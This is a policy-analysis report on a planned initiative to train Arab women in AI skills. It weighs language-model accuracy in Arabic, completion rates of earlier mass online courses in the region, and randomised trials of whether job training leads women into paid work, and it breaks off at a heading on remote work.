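Models are less reliable when they write in dialect. Al Kautsar and colleagues asked for replies in the dialect of a particular country and checked them with a language-identification program. The program matched only 45% of GPT-5's replies and 51% of Gemini's to the right country. These results probably understate the models' accuracy, because neighbouring dialects overlap and the program failed to recognise about a quarter of the models' standard Arabic. A learner can follow an explanation in a dialect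 slightly different from her own, though she may not want to send customers a message written in one.

Small models are much weaker. Altakrori and colleagues tested 19 free models small enough to run on an ordinary computer or a modest server. On average, the models answered 62.8% of questions correctly in English, 51.9% in standard Arabic and 47.7% in dialect. Guessing would score 25%. Moroccan was the dialect with the lowest average, at 45%. The drop from English to standard Arabic was more than twice the further drop to dialect. These models date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones may do better, but the organisers should test any free tool in Arabic before building lessons around it.

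### Arabic courses that already exist

Al Bayan's *130,000 Young Arabs Join "AI for Employment" Programme* (2026) describes a free programme in Arabic from the oil company Crescent Petroleum and Edraak, an online learning platform based in Jordan. More than 130,000 people joined within two months, and over half were women. That is at least 65,000 women, about two-thirds of the number the initiative aims to train in three years.

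The programme has four courses, which teach AI tools for everyday work, prompting and uses in particular occupations. Participants who finish all four receive a certificate. Al Bayan did not report how many had, and usually far more people enrol in a free online course than complete it.

Demand for an introductory AI course in Arabic is strong, and Edraak already meets much of it. If the initiative's first tier teaches the same material, many of its learners could have taken a similar course without the initiative. The partners would add more by using Edraak's course or a similar one as the first tier and spending their money on the next two tiers, where Arabic material is harder to find. They could also pay for tutors and study groups, which free online courses rarely provide.

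Edraak's figures also indicate who responds to an open invitation. About half the participants had a bachelor's degree, and roughly another quarter had finished secondary school. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Algeria had the most participants. Iraq was also well represented, but Al Bayan did not name Yemen, Sudan or Somalia.

### Who can get online?

UNDP reports that mobile broadband networks reach 95% of people in the Arab States but only 70% use the internet. At least a quarter of the population, or about 120 million people, must therefore live within range of a network but not use the internet, so building more masts would not help them.

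UNDP attributes the difference to cost and a lack of digital skills. Both explanations are plausible, but in a regional paper the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, describes data on digital skills in the region as "exceedingly sparse". This matters for a programme that plans to offer lessons, because nobody can tell how many of the people offline need lessons and how many need cheaper internet access.

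The gap between women's and men's internet use in the Arab States did not narrow between 2019 and 2025. ITU measures this gap by dividing the percentage of women online by the percentage of men, so 1 means equality. ITU's *Data show a lack of progress in closing the gender gap* (2025) gives the Arab States a score of 0.86 in both years. Africa's score rose from 0.70 to 0.78 over the same period. Worldwide, 71% of women and 77% of men were online, a score of about 0.92 (ITU, 2025).

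Differences between countries are larger still. The ITU report *State of digital development and trends in the Arab States region* found a gap of 82 percentage points in internet use between the most and least connected countries. Yet the Arab States as a whole scored 78 out of 100 in ITU's 2026 index of digital development, almost the same as the world average of 79, according to CADE's *ITU report says global connectivity is improving, but gaps remain*.

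None of this is likely to stop the initiative from reaching its target. If 64% of the region's roughly 150 million women of working age are online, as ITU's figure for all women suggests, about 96 million could take an online course. The training track would need to enrol only about one in a thousand of them. Poor access will mainly affect which women take part. With open online enrolment, most places would probably go to educated women in well-connected cities, as Edraak's figures suggest.

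### Data, devices and war

Fixed broadband is half as common in the region as worldwide, so many learners would depend on mobile data. An hour of video at modest quality uses roughly half a gigabyte. An 11-hour video course, the average in UNDP's earlier programme, would use five or six gigabytes, while text and audio lessons would use a small fraction of that. The limited reach of 5G, which UNDP puts at 13% of the population, matters much less because older networks can carry video.

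A woman can learn to use a chatbot on a phone, if she owns one or can borrow one regularly. Building a product is much easier on a laptop, so the higher tiers could exclude poorer women even if the lessons are free. UNDP's outline does not mention data allowances, laptops or places to study. Partnerships with mobile companies could reduce the cost, and UNDP already works with one, Ooredoo.

War makes regular study harder. A woman in Sudan or Yemen may lose electricity for days or have to leave home halfway through a course. Weekly live classes with fixed deadlines would exclude her, but she might be able to finish lessons she can download and study at any time. The organisers may also need to check which AI services are available in each country, since American companies have previously kept theirs out of countries under US sanctions, such as Syria.

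UN Women's AI School offers material for slow connections and teaches how to use small models that run without the internet. These models are also the worst at Arabic, though some are far better than others. In tests by Altakrori and colleagues, Qwen3-4B scored 65.5% in English but only 27.6% in Arabic dialects, barely better than guessing. The slightly smaller NileChat-3B scored 52.7% in the dialects.

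## What have earlier mass-training programmes achieved?

Earlier programmes in the region enrolled very large numbers of people, but their organisers rarely reported how many finished, and none published how many found work. A million people joined the largest Emirati scheme, One Million Arab Coders, but studied for an average of only five hours each. In trials of free online courses elsewhere, at most 10% of people finished a course. At a 10% completion rate, the initiative would have to enrol about a million women for 99,000 to complete its training.

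The organisers or their partners supplied all the totals below. They often use the word "trained" without explaining what a person had to do.

| Programme | People who joined | People who finished or earned a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| One Million Arab Coders (UAE, from 2017) | over 1 million | 100,000 final projects; over 1,000 advanced certificates |
| One Million Prompters (UAE, from 2024) | no figure | no figure |
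| FutureSkills4All (UNDP, first year) | 9,902 | over 15,000 courses completed; no figure for people |
| Future Skills Academy (UNDP, from 2025) | about 13,400 women | no figure for women |
| sAIdaty (UAE, first edition) | no figure | 500 women "trained" |
| AI-Forward (UAE, 2024) | 100 places for women | no figure |
| Elevate (Saudi Arabia, first phase) | no figure | 796 or 1,000 women "trained" |
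| AI for Women (Saudi participants) | over 16,000 women | about 5,000 women |
| SAMAI (Saudi Arabia) | over 1 million, 52% of them women | over 1 million |

### One Million Arab Coders

One Million Arab Coders offered free programming courses through the American online education company Udacity. The Dubai Future Foundation, which hosted the new initiative's launch, led the scheme. The original plan was for one million people to graduate within three years, according to the UAE Government's *One Million Coders*.

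The news site Eye of Riyadh reported that fewer than half of the 466,122 registrations led to a completed application (217,515). The first 100,000 students began on 28 January 2018.

The UAE Government counted over 22,000 people who completed the programme in its first year, about 6% of the more than 375,000 who registered. If all 22,000 were among the 100,000 who started lessons in January, 22% of that group completed it.

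Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid commends successful completion of One Million Arab Coders Initiative* gives the final totals. One million people from 80 countries joined, spent five million hours studying and completed 100,000 "graduation projects". At most 10% of participants therefore finished a project, and fewer if some people completed several. Just over 1,000, or about one participant in a thousand, earned a nanodegree, Udacity's name for its longer, job-focused courses.

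By the end, the organisers were describing a different goal. Khalfan Belhoul, the foundation's chief executive, said in Dubai Media Office's *"One Million Arab Coders" achieves quantum leaps in empowering Arab youth* that its key aim had been to give more than a million young Arabs access to free digital courses. The scheme met that aim but produced far fewer than a million graduates, even if each project came from a different person.

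Neither statement gives the number of women or the number of people who found work. The best-documented success is Mahmoud Shahoud, a Syrian refugee in Turkey who won the scheme's $1 million prize. Warner (2022) interviewed him for *New data reveals legacy of 'One Million Arab Coders' initiative*. He had used the free training to build an app for forming good habits, which people had installed more than 200,000 times. He was still working alone but planned to hire someone. His case shows that a free course can help a determined learner start a business, but not how often this happens.

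In May 2024 Dubai set another target of training a million people. Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches the 'One Million Prompters' initiative* describes a three-year plan to teach people to write instructions for AI tools. Registration did not open until January 2025, according to Dubai Media Office's *DCAI opens global registrations*. By early December 2026, about two and a half years after the launch, no total for enrolments or completions had surfaced. The course introduces generative AI and its uses at work and in daily life, so its results would have been a useful guide to the new initiative's first tier.

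### UNDP's "participation rate of 165%"

UNDP and the Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum Knowledge Foundation launched FutureSkills4All in 2023 with Coursera, an American company that sells online courses from universities and businesses. *Future Skills Academy* (AlSutari, 2025) reports that 9,902 learners completed over 15,000 courses in the programme's first year, "with a participation rate of 165% of the 6,000 available licences".

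The percentage comes from dividing 9,902 learners by 6,000 licences, so it measures how many people used each licence on average. AlSutari does not explain why there were more learners than licences. The organisers probably reassigned licences when their first users finished or stopped studying. If so, more dropouts could raise the rate, because each would free a licence for another learner.

The 15,000 completed courses are better evidence of achievement. They average about 1.5 per learner, though some people may have finished several and others none. The courses were fairly short, at less than eight hours of study per completed course.

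AlSutari also describes people who benefited. Mohammed Al-Husseini, a telecommunications graduate from north-eastern Syria, found a better job in data analysis after 400 hours of training, about 35 times the programme's average. Zahra Bashir, an engineer at Iraq's electricity ministry, earned a certificate in English and now teaches it to more than 94 colleagues for extra pay. Her example suggests that AI is not always the most useful subject. But UNDP chose these examples and did not publish the share of learners who found work or earned more.

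The Future Skills Academy succeeded this programme in 2025. AlSutari gave its target as one million learners a year, but within months UNDP was aiming for 25,000 in 2025, while keeping a target of 10 million by 2030. The Knowledge Foundation's *Future Skills Academy records wide interaction and creates tangible knowledge impact* (MBRF, 2025) reported 4,721 completed courses and 45,385 hours of learning by June 2025. These figures do not give a completion rate without the number of enrolments on the same date. UNDP's later count of 13,400 women covers only enrolments, so it does not give one either.

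### Small courses for women in the UAE

The Dubai Business Women Council and the American software company Oracle ran a much smaller programme called sAIdaty. When launching the second edition, Oracle (2025) reported that the first had lasted a year and taught the basics of cloud computing and AI to 500 women in business or professional jobs. It included workshops with Oracle specialists. Oracle did not report how many women enrolled, or whether they later earned more or expanded their companies.

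AI-Forward, the data-labelling course for 100 Emirati women, was smaller still. Dark Reading covered only the launch, describing online classes and quizzes arranged to fit participants' schedules. No account of the course's results had surfaced by early December 2026.

Small courses can offer more personal attention, but they are hard to expand. To train 33,000 women a year, the initiative would need to run 66 programmes the size of sAIdaty. It would also have to find teachers in countries where Oracle has far fewer staff than in Dubai.

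### Why the Saudi figures differ

Organisations in Saudi Arabia have reported training 796, 16,000 and 666,000 women in AI. The smallest figure comes from Elevate, an international programme that the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) and Google Cloud launched in 2022. They planned to train 25,000 women in emerging markets within five years.

The first phase of Elevate trained 796 women from 28 countries, according to a Saudi Gazette report of March 2024. ITU's *Elevate*, an entry in a UN list of technology projects, gives the number as 1,000. SDAIA may have admitted 1,000 women, of whom 796 finished, a completion rate of about 80%, but neither source confirms this.

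A Riyadh research centre, ICAIRE, now runs Elevate's second phase with Microsoft. According to Leaders MENA, the course takes 26 hours over six weeks and includes workshops and mentors. The women receive a certificate for attending and funding to take a separate Microsoft exam that tests their knowledge.

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that a programme with the same Saudi partners had certified more than 3,000 women in over 110 countries and aimed to train 5,000. Microsoft did not name the programme, but it is almost certainly Elevate. If so, it had reached about 12% of its 25,000 target after more than three of its five years. Microsoft also did not specify which of the two certificates it was counting.

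Saudi Arabia's communications ministry, MCIT (2026), announced in June that a separate programme, "AI for Women", had trained more than 16,000 Saudi women, more than twice as many as in the next country in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Ajel News' *Saudi Arabia leads Europe and Middle East in AI training for women* (2026) reports that Zainab Alamin, a Microsoft executive, later said 5,000 had earned certificates and 21 had won scholarships. About 31% of the women counted as trained therefore had a certificate. The 5,000 certificates are unrelated to Elevate's goal of training 5,000 women.

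"AI for Women" is probably the Saudi part of AI Skills 4 Women, a free online course from Microsoft and the training company Founderz. Both programmes have Microsoft and the network Tech Saudi Advocates as partners and offer scholarships for further study. Founderz's *AI Skills 4 Women* also lists Women in AI as a partner, so one of the new initiative's three organisers already promotes a similar course.

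That course takes about three hours. If the identification is right, more than two-thirds of the Saudi women had not earned a certificate for it, though some may still have been working towards one.

The worldwide total for the course has the same weakness as the Saudi totals. Founderz wrote in *AI Skills 4 Women Returns After Training 57,000 Women Worldwide* that 57,000 women "completed" the course, and also that it had "trained" 57,000. It claimed a completion rate twice the industry average, without giving either rate. If the average is 10%, the course's rate would be 20%, and 57,000 completions would require about 285,000 enrolments, a number Founderz does not mention. The 57,000 may therefore be enrolments.

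The claim that 666,000 women were trained in a single year covers several national programmes, according to *Saudi Arabia trains 666,000 women, reinforcing global lead in AI empowerment*, a Saudi Gazette article republished by Zawya. One is SAMAI, a campaign to teach a million Saudis the basics of AI. More than a million people registered and 52% of participants were women, according to the Saudi Ministry of Education's *A National Celebration*. If the two counts cover the same period, SAMAI alone could account for about 520,000 of the 666,000.

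The ministry also says that SAMAI trained and certified over a million people. If only about that many registered, nearly everyone finished, which would be extraordinary for a free mass course. Either the requirements were very light or registrations were much higher than the rounded figure. The 666,000 may also include some women more than once, because a woman could take both a SAMAI course and one that SDAIA's academy offered with Microsoft.

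Very few people in such totals become specialists. Middle East AI News' *SDAIA trains 779,000 in data & AI skills* gives an earlier total for women and men together, of whom 9,775, or about one in 80, were specialists. If the same share applied to the 666,000 women, about 8,400 of them would be specialists.

Arab News' *'A model the world should study'* (2026) seems to attribute the figure of 666,000 women trained to Stanford University's AI Index. The Saudi Gazette article credits Stanford only with ranking Saudi Arabia first for women's empowerment in AI. Neither newspaper explains how the figure was calculated, so Stanford's name should not make it more convincing.

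### How many people finish free online courses?

The largest published record of completion comes from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) covers 12.67 million registrations between 2012 and May 2018 for the two universities' massive open online courses (MOOCs), which anyone can join.

In the last year of the data, 3.13% of people who opened a course passed it, down from a peak of 5.91% three years earlier. These figures exclude people who registered but never opened the course, who made up 52% of registrations in the average course. As a share of all registrations in the last year, the completion rate was about 1.8%.

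Many people open a free course only to look around, so the low completion rate exaggerates failure. Among those who said at the start that they intended to finish, 15.4% did. The rate was 46% among those who paid for a certificate. The completion rate also leaves out useful skills gained by people who stop early. A nurse, for example, might learn to check a chatbot's summary and then leave the course.

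Of the 1.1 million people who first joined a Harvard or MIT course in 2015–16, only 12% registered for another the next year. The initiative has three tiers, and most women who take the first may likewise never start the second.

Learners in poor countries also earned certificates less often. In 2017–18, countries that the UN rates very high on human development, its measure of health, education and income, had about 15 certificates for every 1,000 enrolments. Countries rated low, such as Yemen and Sudan, had about five. Learners had to pay for these certificates, which explains part of the gap. A free certificate in Arabic would remove the obstacles of cost and language, but unreliable electricity and internet access would remain.

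Two randomised trials during the pandemic used a lottery to decide who was offered free access to job-related courses. *Is online job training for all?* (Novella, Rosas-Shady and Freund, 2024) covers the trial in Costa Rica, which offered free Coursera courses and certificates. About 42% of those offered them enrolled and 10% completed a course, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Evaluating the Impact of Public Online Job Training Courses for COVID-19-Affected Workers*. This means about 24% of those who enrolled completed a course. Men and people from richer households were more likely to finish.

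About 21,000 people applied to the trial in Colombia, and about 13,000 of them won free certificates in the lottery. Half of the winners enrolled in a course, but only 7% completed one, according to *Massive Open Online Courses and Labor Market Outcomes*. Everyone in both trials had applied for a place, so a lack of interest at the start cannot explain the low rates.

The offer of free courses did not clearly raise employment in either country, though so few people finished that these trials could have missed a benefit for those who did. In Costa Rica, Novella and colleagues found no significant effect about two years later. In Colombia, formal employment rose by 10% among people who completed a course. But the lottery did not determine who finished, and people determined enough to finish may also be better at finding jobs.

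### What raises completion

Reminders do little to raise enrolment or completion. The Costa Rican programme emailed everyone with free access weekly, and its staff also telephoned some of them every two weeks to offer help and encouragement. The calls had no additional effect on enrolment or completion. Dustin Tingley, who worked on a separate study of low-cost ways to support online learners, similarly said it was "difficult to increase the completion rate" (*In intervention study, MOOCs don't make the grade*, Harvard Gazette, 2020).

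Charging a fee would probably not help either, even though paying learners have a high completion rate. People who pay are usually more committed and have more time to study. A fee would select for such women without making anyone else more likely to finish, and it would exclude some of the women the initiative most needs to reach.

Personal support is more promising. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente cite research on colleges which found that advisers, tutors and groups of fellow students helped most. Unlike a reminder, a tutor can explain a mistake, and classmates notice when someone stops attending. Women in AI's local members could organise study groups, although 99,000 learners would need almost 4,000 groups of 25.

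More intensive courses also cost more per person. The Inter-American Development Bank's review *Bridging Skills and Employment* found that advanced digital training can help people move into technology jobs, but that high costs and selective entry may limit how many people it reaches.

A shorter course is easier to finish, so it can raise the completion rate without improving the teaching. The organisers could divide a 26-hour course into several short ones and award a certificate for each, so that a woman with little time would get credit for the parts she finished. This would also produce many more completions from the same amount of learning, so the partners should publish course hours alongside the number of certificates.

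### Does showing a certificate help?

*The value of non-traditional credentials in the labor market* (Athey and Palikot, 2024) tested whether people benefit from displaying a certificate they already have. The randomised trial covered 880,000 people who had recently finished a Coursera course in business or technology. All lived in developing countries or had no college degree.

Half of the participants received up to two messages encouraging them to add the certificate to their LinkedIn profile, with a tool that did this in two clicks. The others could still add it by copying and pasting a link. Athey and Palikot examined the profiles of about 37,000 participants eight to twelve months later.

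Without the messages, 17.3% reported a new job. The messages raised this by one percentage point (margin of error about 0.1 to 1.9 points). The gain came mainly from the third of participants with the poorest job prospects, for whom it was about 1.3 points. The results for the other two-thirds were too uncertain to show any benefit.

The messages raised the share of people who displayed a certificate by only 2.8 percentage points. The figure of 17 points in the paper's abstract is an error; 17% is the relative increase. If displaying the certificate caused all the extra jobs, it must have greatly helped the few people whom the messages persuaded. Athey and Palikot estimate that it raised their chance of a new job by 24 percentage points, but this figure is very uncertain.

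Another explanation is that the messages led people to update their profiles, adding jobs they already had. Athey and Palikot checked this by counting only jobs that began at least four months later. The gain fell to 0.6 points and became less certain. Profiles in the two groups were otherwise almost equally long, which suggests that the messages did not cause a general update. Displaying a certificate probably helps a little, but the trial does not establish how much.

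The trial also cannot show whether the courses themselves were worth taking, because everyone had already finished one. About two-thirds of the people whose profiles Athey and Palikot studied were men, and the main results combine men and women. LinkedIn will be less useful where employers hire through relatives, newspapers or government examinations.

If a one-percentage-point gain applied to 99,000 Arab women with certificates, about 1,000 more would report a new job. Some of these jobs would be promotions, since the trial also counted new positions with the same employer. A tool for adding certificates to LinkedIn would cost little per woman, so it could be worth including even for a small effect.

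### How many women would have to enrol?

The number of women who must enrol for 99,000 to finish is 99,000 divided by the completion rate. At a rate of 10%, for example, 990,000 women must enrol (99,000 ÷ 0.10). The last column shows what would happen if the initiative enrolled only 99,000 women.

| Completion rate | Enrolments needed for 99,000 to finish | Enrolments needed per year | Women who finish if 99,000 enrol |
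|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% | 3,300,000 | 1,100,000 | 2,970 |
| 10% | 990,000 | 330,000 | 9,900 |
| 31% | about 319,000 | about 106,000 | about 30,700 |
| 60% | 165,000 | 55,000 | 59,400 |

The 3% rate is close to the Harvard and MIT figure for people who opened a course. The 10% rate is from the Costa Rican trial, but it was a share of everyone who received the offer. The 31% rate is the share of Saudi women in the Microsoft programme who earned certificates. The 60% rate is an assumption about a course with tutors, small groups and some selection of applicants, and no programme here reported a rate that matches it.

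An open course could perhaps attract enough women at the 10% rate. Edraak's free Arabic programme enrolled at least 65,000 women in two months, which would be 390,000 a year if demand stayed that high. At the 3% rate, the initiative would need to enrol women at almost three times Edraak's early pace for three years.

At a 60% completion rate, the initiative could reach its target with far fewer enrolments, but it would have to support 55,000 women a year. In groups of 25, that would require 2,200 groups a year, each with its own tutor.

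## Does training lead women to paid work?

Training can help women find work, but a short course alone may not. In Jordan, a 45-hour course for women graduates had no measurable effect on their employment. Programmes in Poland, Argentina and Colombia moved women into technology jobs, but they chose women who already had technical skills or trained participants for four months. No completed trial of whether AI training helps women find work had been found by early December 2026. The initiative could run one by offering some of its places by lottery.

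### The argument in four steps

The argument for the training track runs as follows:

1. Women lack AI skills.
2. A course can supply them.
3. Employers want these skills.
4. Women who finish the course will therefore find paid work.

Training may not lead to paid work even if the first three steps hold. Suppose an accounting graduate in a small Jordanian town learns to check invoices with AI, and an employer in Amman offers her a job. She may still turn it down if the journey takes two hours and nobody can look after her child.

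UNDP has set a target for the number of women trained but not for the number in work. The initiative could therefore meet its goal without anyone learning whether training leads women to paid work.

### Do women lack AI skills?

Women in paid work use AI slightly less than men, but a lack of education does not explain the gap. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) reports a difference of 4.1 percentage points in use at work across 35 European countries. The gap was wider between women and men with the same education and experience. It was concentrated in the jobs that generative AI could affect most, where a difference in use is likely to matter more.

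The gap may also be closing without any special programme. The same paper cites later research that found much smaller differences by the end of 2025, so women may simply have started later.

Some women avoid AI because they disapprove of its effects. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) reports that the gender gap in frequent personal use was especially wide among people worried about AI's effects on mental health and the environment. It exceeded 45 percentage points among young people with good digital skills and strong worries. The women in that group could already use technology well, so teaching them to write prompts would not address their reasons for avoiding AI. A course that discussed the risks honestly might, but the paper relies on correlations and matched comparisons and did not test such a course.

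Neither paper covers the Arab States. An Arab woman who has never had an office job may lack skills that a European office worker learned years ago, so the first step could hold more strongly in the region than in Europe.

### Do employers want AI skills?

Recruiters seem to prefer applicants with AI skills. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) asked 1,725 people with hiring experience, nearly all in Britain or the United States, to choose between pairs of invented CVs for jobs as an office assistant, graphic designer or software engineer. The researchers randomly varied whether a CV mentioned AI skills and what proof it offered. Mentioning AI skills raised the chance of an interview by about 8 to 15 percentage points.

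Certificates usually helped applicants little more than simply stating that they had the skills. The main exception was for office assistants without higher education. A university's AI certificate raised their chance of an interview by up to 25 percentage points, compared with similar applicants who had no AI skills. If this holds in Arab countries, the initiative's certificates would help women without degrees most, provided employers recognise the issuer.

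Recruiters in the experiment had to pick one CV from each pair, so the results show that AI skills can move a woman ahead of another applicant, but they can't show that employers would create more jobs. Her advantage would also shrink as more applicants listed the same skills, and free courses are already increasing their number.

Recruiters who seldom used AI gave much less credit for it. Nobody has published a similar experiment with Arab employers, and many small firms in the region may resemble this group. Microsoft, which sells AI products, funded the research through its AI Economy Institute.

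Jobs that require AI skills also tend to pay more. Stephany and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis in which advertisements for such jobs offered about 20% more than comparable ones. A course would not necessarily raise a woman's pay by that much, because firms that ask for AI skills may pay more anyway, and many of these advertisements are for people who build AI systems, which a short course does not teach.

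### Six programmes tested by lottery

Researchers have tested several programmes with similar aims by using lotteries to assign places. None of the programmes taught generative AI, but the tests are better evidence on the fourth step than any count of graduates who found jobs, because the outcomes of people who lost the lottery show what would have happened without the training.

| Programme | People in the trial | What it offered | Result | Last measured |
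|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage vouchers, Jordan | About 1,350 women graduates | Minimum wage paid to the employer for up to six months | Employment up 38 points at first, then no significant effect | After the vouchers expired |
| Soft-skills course, Jordan | The same women | 45 hours over nine days | No significant effect on employment | 27 months after the course |
| Coding bootcamp, Argentina and Colombia | 803 women | 170 hours over four months | Better coding skills and a higher chance of a technology job | Shortly after the course |
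| Mentoring, Poland | 298 women | Weekly meetings for four months | Technology jobs up 15 points | 12 months |
| Portfolio projects, Poland | 384 women with usable data | Six assignments, one every two weeks | Technology jobs up 11 points | 12 months |
| Year Up, United States | 2,544 women and men aged 18 to 24 | One year, full-time | Annual earnings up 30% | Seventh year |

#### Jordan

The Jordanian trial is the most relevant because it tested both training and paid work experience on educated Arab women. Its participants graduated in 2010 from eight public community colleges, which offer two-year courses. At graduation, 93% wanted to work. Sixteen months later only 23% of women graduates had a job, according to an early draft by Groh, Krishnan and colleagues, *Soft Skills or Hard Cash?*

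A computer assigned the women to four groups. Each woman in the first group received a voucher that would pay any registered firm 150 dinars ($210) a month if it hired her. The second group could attend a free course in communication, teamwork, customer service and job interviews. The third group was offered both, and the fourth was offered neither.

A well-regarded Jordanian organisation taught the course, which covered skills that employers said they wanted. About 62% of the women offered a place attended. The training improved their outlook on life, but surveys over the next two years found no significant rise in employment. The first survey's results made a gain of more than about seven percentage points unlikely, though the survey could have missed a smaller one.

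The vouchers increased employment while they lasted. In *Do Wage Subsidies Provide a Stepping-Stone to Employment for Recent College Graduates?*, Groh, Krishnan and colleagues (2016) found that the effect remaining after the vouchers expired was small and no longer significant. Their explanation is that the women's work had not become valuable enough to justify the minimum wage. For example, a firm that gained 120 dinars a month from a graduate's work would hire her while the government paid her wages, and let her go when it had to pay 150 dinars itself.

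If this explanation is right, AI training could help. A firm would have a reason to keep the same graduate if AI helped her produce work worth 180 dinars. But productivity trials usually compare people who already have work to do. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that many of these trials take place in artificial settings, so faster work in a trial does not prove that a firm would hire another graduate.

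#### Argentina and Colombia

The Latin American bootcamp taught women how to build complex web pages and how to apply for jobs, and gave them access to a job bank. It required about 10 hours of study a week. Aramburu (2020) registered the study's design, in which 402 applicants received a place and a scholarship for 60% to 80% of the fee, while 401 received neither.

Aramburu, Goicoechea and Mobarak (2021), in *Coding Bootcamps for Female Digital Employment*, found that the offer improved women's coding skills and their chance of a technology job, and left them better protected in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. This is good evidence for the second step, since the women learned what the course set out to teach. The results are less useful as a forecast for 2027, because AI agents can now write simple web pages. They also cover only the months soon after the course.

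#### Poland

*Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women* (Athey and Palikot, 2022) tested two programmes run by Dare IT, a Polish social organisation. One paired each woman with an experienced woman in technology, who introduced her to hiring managers and advised her on applications. In the other, women designed an app or built a web application with feedback from practitioners, and could then show their work to employers. The second programme cost about $15 per person.

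Applicants to both programmes needed technical skills before they began. For the projects, they had to read and speak English at an intermediate level and know a professional design or programming tool well. The programmes helped these women prove their ability or meet employers, which is easier than training a beginner.

About half of the mentoring effect, and perhaps a third of the projects' effect, came from women taking technology jobs instead of other jobs. Mentoring raised the share with a new job of any kind from 57% to 65%, and the projects raised it from 50% to 57%, but both increases could be due to chance. These results do not show that either programme brought women into work who would otherwise have had none, though the technology jobs may be much better than the other jobs the women would have taken.

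The trials were also small, and small trials that find a clear effect tend to overstate it. Athey and Palikot took job dates from LinkedIn, where some women had given only the year. A simpler comparison that excluded those women gave a mentoring effect of nine points rather than 15. Mentoring probably helped, but 15 points is a high estimate to use for planning.

### What separates the programmes that worked

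The successful programmes gave women more than lessons. Mentors offered introductions, the bootcamp had links to firms, and the projects produced work that an employer could inspect. Before designing the project programme, Athey and Palikot interviewed hiring managers at 12 Polish technology companies, who doubted that women applicants had practical experience and distrusted generic online certificates. The managers said a finished project could change their minds.

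Jordan's nine-day soft-skills course gave employers nothing comparable to examine. They could not tell from it whether a graduate would be productive, and it created no vacancies.

Demand for workers also differed. Poland's technology sector employed 250,000 people in 2021. It paid nearly three times the national median wage, and pay was rising by 9% a year. Jordan's graduates entered a market in which nearly half the women aged 20 to 24 who wanted work could not find it. The Polish programmes might have achieved much less in such a market, and no trial has tested them there.

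More time in training seems to help too, though the evidence is mixed. Year Up, an American programme, trains young people on low incomes full-time for jobs in information technology and finance. Social Programs That Work's *Evidence Summary for Year Up's Original Model* (2026) describes a trial in eight US locations and reports an earnings gain of $8,251 in the seventh year. Few training programmes have shown such a lasting effect. But teaching 99,000 women full-time for a year would be a very different undertaking from the course UNDP has outlined.

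Different women also needed different help. Mentoring raised the share of mothers working in technology from 24% to 59%, while the share among women without children rose by about seven percentage points. Mentoring also seemed to help women in small towns more than those in Warsaw. The projects helped women with less than five years of work experience but had no detectable effect on those with more. These subgroups were small, so the figures are uncertain, but the pattern makes sense. A mother returning to work may have lost touch with people who could recommend her, while a recent graduate has little work to show.

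A women-only format may also help. *Does Course Structure Increase STEM Employment for Women and Underrepresented Minorities* (2024) examined three American coding bootcamps. Participants in the bootcamp designed for women were about twice as likely to finish both the course and an apprenticeship. But the women chose their own bootcamp, so those in the women's course may already have differed from the others.

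The initiative could combine these lessons without mentoring all 99,000 women. Everyone could take a basic course, and those with suitable skills could then complete a project for a real organisation. At the Polish price, projects for 10,000 women would cost $150,000. Arabic teaching, expert feedback and support for less experienced learners would add to the cost. Women in AI could reserve its mentors for mothers and women outside the large cities.

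### Trials of AI training are only beginning

At least two trials are now testing AI training directly. One is *AI Integration in Hiring*, listed in the AEA RCT Registry, the American Economic Association's public register of economic experiments. Researchers from Oxford, Lahore and California are randomly assigning job applicants to AI training and also testing AI as a tool for assessing CVs. The trial runs from July 2026 to the end of 2027 and will measure recruitment and later performance at work.

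*Using Generative AI Well*, listed in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a Swiss trial of a 90-minute workshop for school students applying for apprenticeships. The trial runs until the end of 2028. The workshop is closer to an introductory lesson than a bootcamp is, but Swiss teenagers and Arab women face very different obstacles.

Jordan may provide more relevant evidence. *Tech for Jobs*, by the American training company Correlation One, describes a technology training programme in all 12 of the country's governorates, designed as a randomised trial with the Middle East office of the research network J-PAL. The company reports that 1,751 participants are in new or better work, 1,297 of them in new jobs. No trial results had appeared by early December 2026, so nobody can yet tell how many of these people would have found work without the programme.

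### What keeps educated Arab women out of work

A shortage of jobs is one obstacle that training cannot remove. UNDP names limited private-sector growth as a problem across the region and reports that young women are twice as likely as young men to be unemployed, meaning they are looking for work but have none. Governments once hired many graduates, but several now have little money to add staff, and private firms have not created enough jobs to replace those posts.

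Employers have further doubts about hiring young women. In surveys that Groh and colleagues cite, Jordanian employers said that women might leave when they married or had children, and that men could work longer hours and travel more easily. A trial period or a recommendation from a trusted colleague might reassure employers more than an AI certificate, which addresses neither concern.

Unpaid care takes up much of the time that a job would need. Women in the region spend five to six times as long on it as men, according to UNDP. A nursery place can free some of that time, but a low wage may not cover the fee, and a nursery that closes at two is of little use to a mother who works until five.

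Transport problems and harassment often make each other worse. A woman who expects to be harassed on a bus may need a taxi. At three dinars each way, commuting by taxi for 22 working days would cost 132 dinars, almost all of the 150-dinar minimum wage that Jordanian graduates faced in 2010. Families may also forbid late journeys. The organisers of the Jordanian course knew this and held their sessions in daylight, at local institutions that parents trusted.

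Social norms matter too, but people can misjudge them. The economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott surveyed 500 young married men in Riyadh for *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020). In private, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Most underestimated how many of the other men in the room agreed.

The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure. Of these men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, about 16% of their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men's wives. The difference in employment was about two percentage points and could have been due to chance.

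The evidence that correcting the men's mistake increased job applications is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased employment. The study also covered only one city, before Saudi women's employment rose sharply. Attitudes in Yemen or rural Egypt may be less favourable, and if so, telling people about them could do harm. But where private support is high, the initiative could survey learners' families and share the results at very little cost.

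### How far remote work can help

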